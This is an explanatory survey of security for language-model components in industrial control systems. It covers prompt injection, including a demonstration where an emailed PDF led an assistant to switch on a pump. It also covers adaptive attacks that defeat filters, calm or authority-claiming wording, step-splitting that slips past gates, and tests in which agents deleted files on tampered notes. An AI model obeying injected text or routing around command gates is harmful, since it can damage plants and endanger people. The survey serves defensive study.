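# Security of Language-Model Components in Industrial Control Systems: Filters and Layered Runtime Defences

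## Language models in industrial plants, and where an attack can be stopped

An industrial control system is the set of computers, controllers and networks that run a physical process, such as an electricity grid, a chemical plant or a water works. It is a kind of operational technology (OT), which is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. In the past few years, vendors and researchers have begun to connect these systems to large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer written requests with text. Some of these models answer maintenance questions or draft the code that runs machines, and a few send commands to equipment. A language-model component is any part of a control system, or of the software around it, that relies on a large language model.

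Language-model components create a security problem because they take ordinary text as input, and text from a hostile source can steer them. A conventional controller, by contrast, accepts a small set of commands in a fixed format. Defenders can screen the text that enters and leaves the model, or they can restrict what the rest of the plant does with the model's output. Researchers have begun to measure how well each approach works against a persistent attacker.

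### How a plant is controlled

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the control loop, the basic unit of industrial control. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the level in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the target value it tries to hold, and sends a correction to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor. The loop then repeats, with each cycle taking from milliseconds to minutes. The result of one loop can also become the setpoint of the next, so a bad setpoint in a higher loop can spread to the loops below it.

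The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. Operators monitor the process and adjust setpoints on screens. Where the equipment is spread over a region, as in a pipeline or a water network, they do this through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre polls its field sites at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds and sends new setpoints as required. A refinery on a single site more often has a distributed control system, in which a supervisory computer sends setpoints to many local controllers. Some critical processes also have a safety instrumented system, which is separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state if the process crosses a limit, whatever the normal controls are doing.

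Engineers commonly sort all this equipment with the Purdue model, a scheme of levels that runs from the machinery at the bottom to the company's offices at the top. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that lists uses of AI at each level.

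| Purdue level | What sits there | Uses of AI in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps, motors | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operators' screens | Predictive models that give early warning of equipment trouble |
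| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems; historians (databases of past readings) | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Business systems, such as email and planning | Language models and agents for business processes; analysis of plant data |

Most AI at the lower levels is predictive, taking in readings and returning a forecast or a classification. CISA places language models mainly at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. That placement is fair, but the models' output can reach much lower levels.

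### From advice to action

The mildest use is search. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory with five years of maintenance logs, where technicians have recorded the same pump fault in different words. When the pump fails again, a language model can match the entries by meaning and retrieve the earlier cases. Products for the control room go further. In September 2026, ControlRooms, a company in Austin, Texas, announced four AI agents for chemical and energy producers. One flags anomalies before conventional alarms fire, using models of the normal pattern across thousands of process variables, and the system then helps staff resolve the problem. A language model suits this second step, which requires condensing many alarms into a short account that an operator can read.

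Models that write control code are closer to the machinery. Siemens sells the Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes PLC code, creates test routines and fixes compile errors, according to the company's *How industrial AI is reshaping automation engineering*. Engineers then review the output instead of building from scratch. Siemens has made the agent available to more than 600,000 users of its engineering software. On 25 November 2026, it extended the agent to a control system common in chemicals, pharmaceuticals, and oil and gas, where the agent explains and checks existing logic and builds new modules. The finished code runs in a controller at Level 1, even if the engineer works in an office.

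Other models operate equipment themselves. In *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills*, Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model, three tools (functions in other software that the model can call). One looked up a spindle speed, one started a drill on a real laboratory production system, and one sent a mobile robot to carry the workpiece. When a user described the part in plain language, the model called the tools in the right order with the right values.

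*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated factory in which language-model agents ran six modules around a conveyor belt. The agents choose an action, carry it out and read the result in a loop. Two of the three designs completed 93% of runs and the third completed 87%, and some of those runs included machines that reported success while doing nothing. The simplest order needed at least 18 tool calls, and the three designs averaged between 71 and 196 seconds on it, far too slow for a control loop that must correct itself every few milliseconds. A language model that acts in a plant is therefore more likely to choose setpoints and start operations than to replace the PLC.

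Vendors are also developing agents for industrial plants, and researchers have built them for power grids. Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a control-room platform that makes both recommendations and automated decisions. It has a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. Honeywell reports that in pilots the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents. The company does not say whether its agents are language models.

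A model with write access can change a setpoint or start a machine, whereas a model that only advises changes nothing until a person carries out its suggestion. CISA similarly distinguishes active from passive AI, and warns that problems with active systems can escalate before operators are aware of them. Advice can also do harm. NIST includes false information that leads operators to take wrong actions among the incidents a plant may face, and a misled assistant can easily produce such information.

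### How text becomes an attack

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a Stuttgart dissertation (Xia, 2026), describes how a model's text leads to a machine's movement. Software first combines a prompt template, which holds the developer's instructions, with input about the task and the state of the plant. The model answers in text. Other software parses the answer into a structured form, and a digital twin, a digital representation that stays synchronised with the plant, turns it into a call to a real component. Xia treats the template as instruction and the input as data, as in ordinary programming. But the model receives both as one stretch of text, so it may treat a sentence from the data as an instruction.

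Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the text into the model's prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives inside a document, log or message that the model reads, and the user may not know it is there. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user enters to get a model to produce what its developers trained or told it to refuse.

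veganmosfet (2025), in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, demonstrated the indirect form on a mock-up of a Siemens SCADA system. The pseudonymous author connected an assistant to the mock-up with permission both to read and to write. The user asked the assistant to summarise a PDF that had come by email, and the factory's main pump switched on. One demonstration on a mock-up gives no rate of success and tells little about a well-defended plant. It does show how easily one assistant can join the two ends of the Purdue model, since the email belongs to the business network and the pump to Level 0.

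Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach their goal. This rate depends on how each study defines the goal. An attempt might count as a success when the model proposes a harmful command, when the equipment carries it out, or only when physical damage follows, so the same trials could yield three different rates. The rate also depends on how hard the attackers tried. A defence with a low rate against fixed attacks may have a higher one against adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or revises to get past that defence. Repeated attempts also make a success more likely. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

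A defence can also refuse a legitimate message or command, which is called a false block. At a plant that handles 500 legitimate commands a day, a false-block rate of 2% means ten false blocks a day.

### A tampered work order, from document to pump

A hypothetical example shows where a defence can act. A tank holds at most 100 cubic metres and now contains 60. The plant draws off 40 cubic metres an hour, and a pump with its flow setpoint at the same rate keeps the level steady. An attacker has altered a routine work order. A language-model assistant reads it and proposes raising the setpoint to 70 cubic metres an hour for two hours. The tank would gain 30 cubic metres an hour, fill up in 80 minutes and spill 20 cubic metres by the end of the two hours. The plant could stop the command at eight points between the work order and the spill.

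An input filter checks the work order before the assistant reads it. Such filters examine text entering or leaving a model, using keywords, a trained classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) or another language model. The filter may well catch a passage that looks like an attack. But a work order consists of instructions, and requests for more flow are normal, so the wording alone may not reveal that this request is false.

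If the text gets through, the model's training and instructions may still stop the attack. Developers can train a model to disregard commands in documents, and the plant can add a standing instruction to treat work orders as information, never as authority to change a setpoint. Both measures act on the model, which is also the component the attacker is trying to steer.

An output filter then checks the assistant's reply and can catch one that is odd or openly dangerous. A proposal of 70 cubic metres an hour for two hours can pass, because the danger depends on the tank's level, which the reply might not mention.

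The assistant's reply must next be turned into a command. With a typed command interface, the assistant fills in a form instead of sending free text to the equipment. The form has fields for the pump, flow and duration, each with a fixed type and range. This blocks commands to anything not on the form, but it still allows any value within range, such as a flow of 70 when the pump's range is 0 to 90.

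How much such an interface enforces depends on whether its rules are in code or in text that the model interprets. In the design of Vieira da Silva and colleagues, a tool's code can set a maximum drill diameter and raise an error if it is exceeded. A rule about sequence, such as using one tool only after another, is written as ordinary text in the tool's description, and a model under an attacker's influence may misinterpret it. Köhle and colleagues put rules about sequence into code. Their software tracks the state of the factory and removes from the model's list any tool whose use would make no physical sense at that moment, such as one that inspects a plate not yet in the machine. They built this for reliability and did not test it against an attacker.

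After the interface comes the gate, code outside the model that checks each proposed command and releases or refuses it. A simple gate might check whether this assistant may change this pump at all, or whether a jump from 40 to 70 is larger than the plant allows in one step. A consequence gate predicts the command's physical effect and refuses it if a limit would be broken. For the tank the prediction is a short sum:

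60 + (70 − 40) × 2 = 120 cubic metres

The tank holds 100 cubic metres, so the gate blocks the command, however plausible the work order was. This check depends on an accurate sensor reading. If a faulty sensor reports 30 cubic metres instead of 60, the same sum gives 90 and the gate releases the command. A gate that fails closed blocks the command whenever a check fails or cannot be completed, including when no reading arrives.

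A model may also try again after a refusal. In the drilling experiment, the lookup tool returned an error for "stainless steel", and the model retried with "stainless" and succeeded. Retrying is useful for finding a material's name, but an assistant that kept retrying after a harmful setpoint was refused would in effect be searching for a value that passes.

With human approval, an operator reviews a command after it passes the gate and before it reaches the pump. Someone who knows the tank may see at once that 70 is too much. But the operator may be reading the assistant's explanation, which is based on the tampered order. CISA warns that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it.

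If the operator approves, the setpoint reaches the PLC, which may have its own limits. Engineers could program it to stop the pump when the tank reaches 90 cubic metres, which would happen an hour after the setpoint change. That limit works wherever the command came from, but it is code, so an attack on an assistant that drafts PLC programs could weaken it. NIST advises plants to leave the keys of PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except during programming, which makes it harder to load an altered program unnoticed.

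The safety instrumented system is the last resort. In this plant it has its own level sensor and closes the inlet valve when the tank reaches 95 cubic metres, after 70 minutes. It receives no work orders, and no language model takes part in its decision. Attackers have reached such equipment by other routes, as with the Triton malware, which Chigullapally and colleagues cite. The system in this plant also guards only against overfilling, so it would not stop a setpoint that spoiled a batch or wore out the pump while the tank stayed below 95 cubic metres.

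A layered defence places several defences at different points so that one can stop what another misses. It works best when the layers fail for different reasons. The input filter, the model and the output filter all evaluate language, so one well-chosen wording might pass all three. A consequence gate with its own sensor readings depends instead on the level in the tank, which wording cannot change.

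### Why a plant is not an office

If a tampered document misleads a language-model assistant in an office, the company may lose money or leak a file, and it can often restore what it lost from a backup. In a plant, a similar attack could spill 20 cubic metres of solvent into the soil, which a backup can't undo. NIST attributes most of the differences between plants and offices to the plant's direct effect on the physical world. It therefore puts safety first among the aims of security, and usually ranks integrity and availability above confidentiality.

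Many SCADA systems are also old. They were designed when plants were isolated from other networks, and Chigullapally and colleagues note that they were built without encryption, intrusion detection or strong authentication. Updating them often means halting production, so plants postpone or skip updates. The route a command takes therefore matters as much as the check on it. If a controller accepts any well-formed command from the network, a gate that checks the assistant's commands protects the pump only if the assistant cannot reach the pump another way.

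Refusing a command can also be dangerous. Suppose that a second tank, upstream of the first, is about to overflow and only this pump can relieve it. A genuine order asks for 70 cubic metres an hour for half an hour, which would bring the first tank to 75 cubic metres, well within its limit. Like many attacks, the order is urgent, unusual and phrased as a command, so a cautious filter could refuse it and the upstream tank would spill. For the same reason, a plant cannot simply let every check fail closed, because refusing to start a cooling pump may cause harm, even though refusing to start a filling pump usually does not.

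NIST lists blocked, or even just delayed, information among the incidents that can leave operators unable to see or control a process. It recommends that plants prepare to fall back in stages, from full automation to an emergency mode with more work for operators and then to manual operation. This requires people who can still run the process by hand, and CISA points out that heavy reliance on AI can erode that skill.

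## What theory says about filtering text and about checking commands

A filter is usually much smaller than the language model it protects, because a large one would add cost and delay to every reply. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this gap in computing power limits what a filter can guarantee. Older work on computer security and control, some of it from the 1970s, describes what a check on commands can guarantee.

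### What the filtering theorem proves

The main theorem is that, for some language models, an attacker can easily produce harmful prompts that no filter can tell apart from innocent ones if it runs in much less time than the model. Since such a filter has to let innocent prompts through, it lets the harmful ones through at nearly the same rate.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These cryptographic puzzles are quick to make but take a large, fixed amount of computation to solve, and adding processors does not make solving them faster. Nobody has proved that they exist, though decades of experience support the assumption. The original design relies on a calculation that seems slow for anyone who cannot factor a very large number, and newer designs rely on other hard problems. The theorem also assumes that the filter cannot inspect the model's weights (the numbers set in training),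 although its developers may test prompts on the model while building the filter. The filter must also accept a wide variety of innocent prompts, because refusing every prompt would be secure but would make the model useless.

An output filter has more information, because it sees both the prompt and the reply. Even so, Ball and colleagues proved that in some settings no efficient output filter can separate harmful replies from harmless ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. In these settings, the harm arises only through consequences that neither the model nor the filter can feasibly work out. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to determine. Many plant commands are easy to judge. For example, a checker can easily judge the setpoint change in the tampered work order if it has the tank's level. A long maintenance plan from the same assistant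 may be much harder to judge.

Neither theorem shows that the filter at a particular plant will fail. Ball and colleagues built a special model for their proof and conceded that its behaviour may be contrived. A later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), argues that an outside party's filter must work for every model, so a single counterexample rules out a general guarantee. That is a good reason to distrust a vendor who promises perfect filtering, but it gives no estimate of how many attacks a real filter stops.

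*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) reaches a related limit without cryptography. If a model can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. For many rules, such as one against programs that would take a harmful action when run, no such algorithm exists. A perfect filter does exist in principle whenever outputs have a maximum length. Even where no perfect filter exists, the average error may be tiny, but that offers little protection against attackers, who look for the texts that the filter gets wrong.

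Two other proofs are also narrower than they may sound. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) rules out a perfect defence that rewrites prompts smoothly and leaves safe ones unchanged, but does not cover blocklists, output filters or human review. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) shows that no mechanism can offer a guarantee if it works only inside a model that handles instructions and data in the same form. The paper recommends several imperfect layers of defence and tight limits on what the model may access.

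### Repeated attempts, false alarms and stacked layers

Once a plant has a filter, the filter's error rates matter more than its theoretical limits. If it misses 2% of attacks, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives an attacker who tries 100 times a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, of getting through at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same 2% chance. Resending the same text doesn't help if the filter always gives it the same verdict, but an attacker who learns from each refusal will probably do better than the formula gives. Limiting the number of attempts is an easy way to reduce the risk, since cutting off a source after five attempts lowers the probability to about 10% under the same assumptions.

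Suppose the filter checks 10,000 legitimate messages a day and refuses 1% of them. The staff will face 100 false alarms a day. If one real attack also arrives and the filter catches it, somebody has to find it among 101 alarms. Checking them all at three minutes each takes about five hours. This assumes that the 1% rate, which the vendor measured on test messages, also holds for the plant's own messages. It may not, because maintenance text is full of commands and warnings.

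Adjusting the filter's strictness trades misses against false blocks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that for any given information about a proposed action, there is a lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate. No combination of filters can do better with the same information. A check that also uses the tank level might, because that reading adds information.

Testing two layers separately cannot show how many attacks will get past both. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. If both layers miss the same attacks, 10% get through. A second layer can also increase the number of legitimate messages refused. Two layers that each refuse 1% of legitimate messages can together refuse up to 2%.

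The 2026 paper by Ball and colleagues includes a small test of two layers in a row. They sent 1,097 known jailbreak prompts to Llama Guard 2, a filter that Meta released in 2024, and 34% passed. Three language models answered these prompts, and the same filter passed between 59% and 67% of the answers. Between 20% and 23% of the original prompts got past both checks, whereas two independent checks that each missed 34% would have let through only 12%. The failures may have overlapped, or the filter may be worse at judging answers than prompts. The test doesn't show which, because the prompts that the filter stopped never reached a model. A study of a simulated nuclear control room, described later, examines this overlap between models directly.

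### The reference monitor

The US Air Force faced a comparable problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and any of them might write a hostile program. The operating systems of the day ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, thought it virtually impossible to validate anything so large. He proposed concentrating protection in a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use data or equipment against what the program's user is allowed to do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test.

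These conditions also apply to a gate in a plant. A gate that the assistant can bypass, the danger noted earlier, fails the condition that it always be invoked. To be tamper-proof, a gate must keep its limits where the assistant cannot change them, which rules out a settings file that the assistant can edit. The size condition rules out a large language model as the gate, because nobody can analyse its billions of parameters to establish how it will respond to every command. A language model can still serve as an extra filter in front of the gate.

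*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. Its system, FORGE, puts a reference monitor at the point where an agent calls its tools. The rules can depend on where a request came from, including the message that started it and any approvals along the way. A plant could use such a rule to refuse every setpoint change that originated in an emailed document.

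The rules can also become hard to check. The agent policy in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules and numerous exemptions, and the paper describes writing such policies as tedious and error-prone. Tether therefore uses a language model to look for a proof that the rules can never lead to a specified bad state. A separate proof checker verifies any proof the model finds, so the guarantee does not depend on trusting the model.

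### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it just before it breaks a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, the technical term for rules that some bad thing never happens. A breach of such a rule must be visible within a single run and after a finite time, and no later event can remedy it. One example is "Never start the drill before the clamp has closed."

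A monitor of this kind can keep a record of earlier steps, which matters when an attacker splits a harmful change into harmless-looking parts. Suppose a pump's setpoint is measured in cubic metres an hour and a gate limits each change to 15. The gate would block a jump from 40 to 70 but allow the same increase in three steps of 10 within an hour. If it also limited the total change in an hour to 20, it would block the third step.

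Such a monitor cannot enforce some other rules. It cannot enforce "every batch is eventually finished", because however long a batch has waited, it might still be finished later. It also cannot exactly enforce a ban on leaking a secret recipe, because whether a reply leaks anything depends on what the reply would have been with a different recipe. "Cooling starts within 30 seconds" is a safety property, but the monitor cannot enforce it by stopping the assistant, because time keeps passing. Schneider made this point about access to shared computers, and it is more serious in a plant, where a reaction keeps heating up while the software waits.

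*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can block a command to open a valve, but it can only observe a pump failing or rain filling a reservoir.

Within these limits, monitors combine more predictably than filters. If one enforces a limit on level and another a limit on pressure, the two together enforce both. Commands are also easier to judge than text. Amer and colleagues show that no algorithm can correctly determine from the text of every program whether it will take a harmful action. A monitor that can intercept every action, however, only has to compare the next one with a list. This advantage disappears when the harm lies in what the action delivers. For example, a monitor may treat loading new code into a PLC as one permitted operation, even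 though the danger is in the code. An exact check can become possible again if the programs are restricted, such as to those guaranteed to finish within a number of steps that can be calculated in advance.

### Shielding, or checking several steps ahead

A physical process keeps moving after a command, so stopping only the last bad step may be too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives controllers that learn by trial and error a shield that plans ahead. Engineers first write the safety rules and a simplified model of everything the plant might do. Software then treats control as a game in which the controller chooses an action and the plant responds in the worst way the model allows. It finds all the states from which the controller can always avoid breaking a rule, and the shield permits only actions that are sure to lead to one of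 them.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. With the inlet valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, while between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To reduce wear, the valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds after each switch. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before anyone may close it again:

93 + 3 × 2 = 99 litres

The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. A simple alarm at 99 would either react too late or force the valve to close early, which would break the rule about wear.

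A shield can come before the controller and give it a list of safe actions, much as the simulated factory of Köhle and colleagues removed impossible tools from its agents' lists. It can also come after the controller and replace unsafe actions with safe ones. Neither placement depends much on how the controller chooses its actions, so the approach should also work for a language model that opens and closes valves.

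A shield can also handle cases where refusing a command is dangerous. In Ray's theory, blocking an action has no outside effect, which is reasonable for an unsent email but wrong for a command to a cooling pump. The tank's shield accounts for what the plant does next and opens the valve when the water is about to run out.

The guarantee holds only if the simplified model matches the real system. If a worn valve let in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could bring the tank to 102. TwinGridShield, described later, is a physics check for a power grid model, and its guarantee needs the same scrutiny.

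The size of the game is another difficulty. Even for this one tank and valve, the game has 602 states, though the number depends on the rules and on the simplified model, which can leave out details of the plant that do not affect the rules. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates much of the work and can calculate a shield against a worst-case opponent before training begins, but its demonstrations take place in small grid worlds, which are far simpler than a refinery.

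### What a monitor cannot judge

A gate receives a command and the state of the plant, and neither shows why someone wants the command carried out. The 100-cubic-metre tank in the work-order example contains 60 cubic metres and supplies 40 an hour. Pumping in 50 an hour for two hours would bring it to 80, which is within the limit, so the gate releases the command whether it comes from a planner or from an attacker who wants to ruin the mixture. Recording the request's origin helps, but a request from an attacker with the planner's password would be recorded as the planner's.

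False measurements also defeat a gate. Schneider assumed that the monitor's input is correct and complete, and a shield relies on its sensor readings. With the faulty level sensor in the work-order example, either one would therefore check commands against a false level. Comparing the level reading with the recorded inflow and outflow can expose the error, unless the attacker has falsified those readings too.

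Finally, a monitor protects only against harms that someone has put into a rule. Schneider warned that there may be many ways to perform a forbidden operation, some buried deep in the system, and that the rule has to include them all. For example, a limit on the pump does not stop a bypass valve from filling the same tank. A rule against overfilling, like the safety system in the work-order example, does not prevent other kinds of damage. The proofs in *Tether* have the same limit, since they establish that the rules exclude the bad states on a list that people have to write.

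## Tests of filters and architectural defences on general-purpose agents

Most measurements of how many attacks real filters let through come from tests on general-purpose agents, which are language models that use tools to read email, edit files or book travel. The results matter to plants because plants often use the same models. For example, the assistant that ran the laboratory drill was an ordinary commercial model.

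### Twelve defences under fixed and adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) used new attacks to retest twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

The results differ because they come from different kinds of test. In a static test, researchers run a defence against a fixed collection of attack texts, which often predates the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which they developed in an automated loop. A language model generated new versions of an attack text, software tried each version on the defended system and scored the result, and the best versions became the starting point for the next round.

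Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the data it reads. Two of the defences only add text to the prompt. Spotlighting puts markers around untrusted text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Training did not help much either. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

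Four of the twelve defences were filters. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts presented the action the attacker wanted as a routine step required by company procedure, and did not look hostile. A filter strict enough to flag them would also flag much ordinary business writing, including work orders.

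People did even better than the automated search. More than 500 entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

These attackers had advantages that a real one may lack. The automated search had access to each filter's confidence score and a large computing budget, because Nasr and colleagues were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Someone who slips a false work order into a plant's inbox gets much less feedback. The 90% figure is therefore a poor forecast for any particular plant, but it is good evidence that a near-zero attack success rate in a static test is an unreliable guide to how a defence would fare against a determined attacker.

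### How much an attacker gains by learning

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured the effect of persistence within a single set of trials. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took turns as attacker and defender in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds each, across 21 scenarios. Only the attacker kept a memory of earlier rounds, and the defender had no protection beyond its instructions.

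In the first round, attackers succeeded against the three defenders in 0%, 0% and 1.0% of contests. By the end of all 15 rounds, the rates had reached 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and they were still rising.

This increase depended on memory as well as repetition. In a follow-up on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those that could not won none, although both had 15 attempts. The formula for independent attempts understates the danger from an attacker who learns. Memory also helped the defenders: in another follow-up, the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defenders could see the earlier rounds too.

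Jain and colleagues then saved 62 successful sequences of attack texts and replayed them. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the model on which the attacker developed them, but in only 12% against the other two models. This weakens one of the simpler defences, a limit on the number of attempts, because an attacker who knows which model a plant uses could practise on a private copy or an ordinary account and send the plant only the text that worked.

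### Resistance against usefulness

A filter can also try to repair a text instead of rejecting it. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to copy the data an agent reads and leave out any injected instructions. DataFilter also receives the user's request, which helps it keep instructions that belong in the document, such as the items on a to-do list. The table compares its results on AgentDojo with those of other defences, including PromptArmor, which uses a larger language model to find the injected text and then deletes it.

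| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Success of the best fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 42.5% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 77.3% | 32.1% | 99% |
| Sandwiching | 82.5% | 21.8% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 71.1% | 35.7% | 94% |
| PromptArmor | 72.2% | 2.5% | 93% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 1.2% | 83% |

The adaptive figures come from a separate run by one of the researchers behind *The Attacker Moves Second*, so small differences between the last two columns mean little, but the large ones are clear. PromptArmor looked almost nine times as strong as sandwiching under fixed attacks, but the two were nearly equal under adaptive attacks. DataFilter did best in both columns, but still let through about five in six adaptive attacks.

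Wang and colleagues had also tried to defeat DataFilter with hand-written texts that addressed the filter directly, but none worked on AgentDojo. A developer's own attempt at an adaptive attack can therefore give false reassurance, even when made in good faith. The filter added little overhead, less than 0.6 seconds and a twentieth of a cent per task.

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked for a defence that was both useful and hard to break. They trained a small attack model by trial and error on 100 examples. The model could send text to the defended system and read the replies, but it could not see the filter's internal scores. They then tested it against seven defences across 13 tasks, such as answering questions and summarising reports.

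No defence combined high usefulness with strong resistance to attack. Without a defence, the target model completed 74% of the tasks correctly when nobody attacked it, and a single attack text succeeded 92% of the time. Sandwiching and PromptArmor kept correct completion at 74% but stopped almost no attacks, with attack success at 91% and 92%. DataSentinel, a detector that treats a text as hostile if it distracts a second model from a simple test task, cut attack success to 52% but also cut correct completion to 55%. The corresponding figures for DataFilter were 49% and 63%.

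DataFilter reduced usefulness by 11 percentage points in these tests but by only 2 on AgentDojo, so the loss depends heavily on the text it filters. A plant would have to measure the loss on its own work orders and logs.

Newer models with built-in protection resisted attacks for longer. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano succeeded at most 2% of the time, while PISmith's first attack model succeeded 24% of the time with a single text. After Yin and colleagues trained the attack model on a wider range of tasks, its success rate rose to 52%.

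### Unfamiliar attacks and calm wording

A filter may also do well on a public test because its developers trained it on similar prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten filter models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The new prompts often framed a harmful request as business or research. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

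The 57-point drop probably overstates how much Qwen3Guard had relied on familiar material. The public set included several hundred harmless prompts, which a filter gets right by letting them through, while nearly all the new prompts were attacks. The new attacks may also have been harder. Even so, a filter that misjudges two-thirds of a new set of attacks offers little protection against someone who writes their own. Young also found that two of the ten filters sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it, a problem specific to filters built from language models.

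Calmly worded attacks are particularly difficult to stop, because filters and models may both associate attacks with urgency and threats. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested file-management agents that can delete files. The instruction to delete came from the agent's stored notes, which an attacker could alter. In one test, all ten model services carried out a casual request that gave a reason and claimed no authority.

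In a related test, alarming language made the same models more likely to comply. A note that claimed special authority and top priority led GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to delete the files every time. Without that claim, they did so in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, respectively. But the casual request shows that an attacker can often succeed without such language, and a filter that looks for threats or claims of authority will then miss the attack.

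The agent's standing instructions made a large difference. In those tests, they did not forbid deletion. When Leong gave 15 models instructions that did, along with a new set of prompts, the models attempted a deletion in 1.8% of 7,500 trials. Jain and colleagues found that instructions can help against some attacks but not others. They added a paragraph telling models to prefer the original task over later text that contradicted it. Attacks that relied on a forged reviewer's score fell from 13 successes in 45 to none, but attempts to extract a password succeeded 18 times in 45 both with and without the added paragraph.

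Leong's work also shows that a single attack success rate can mislead, because the rate depends on how success is defined. The same 14,294 trials give a rate of 1.2% if success means deleting exactly the protected folder, 12.9% if it means deleting that folder or one that contains it, and 20.2% if it means deleting anything at all.

### Where filters work best

Filters have worked much better against one well-defined kind of content. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check the text entering and leaving its Claude models, mainly for help with making chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic writes down what is allowed and what is forbidden, uses language models to generate many examples of each, and trains the classifiers on them.

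*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that red teams, people who attack a system to test it, spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. An improved version raised refusals in real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. A few people still beat all eight levels of a public challenge against it in February 2025, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak.

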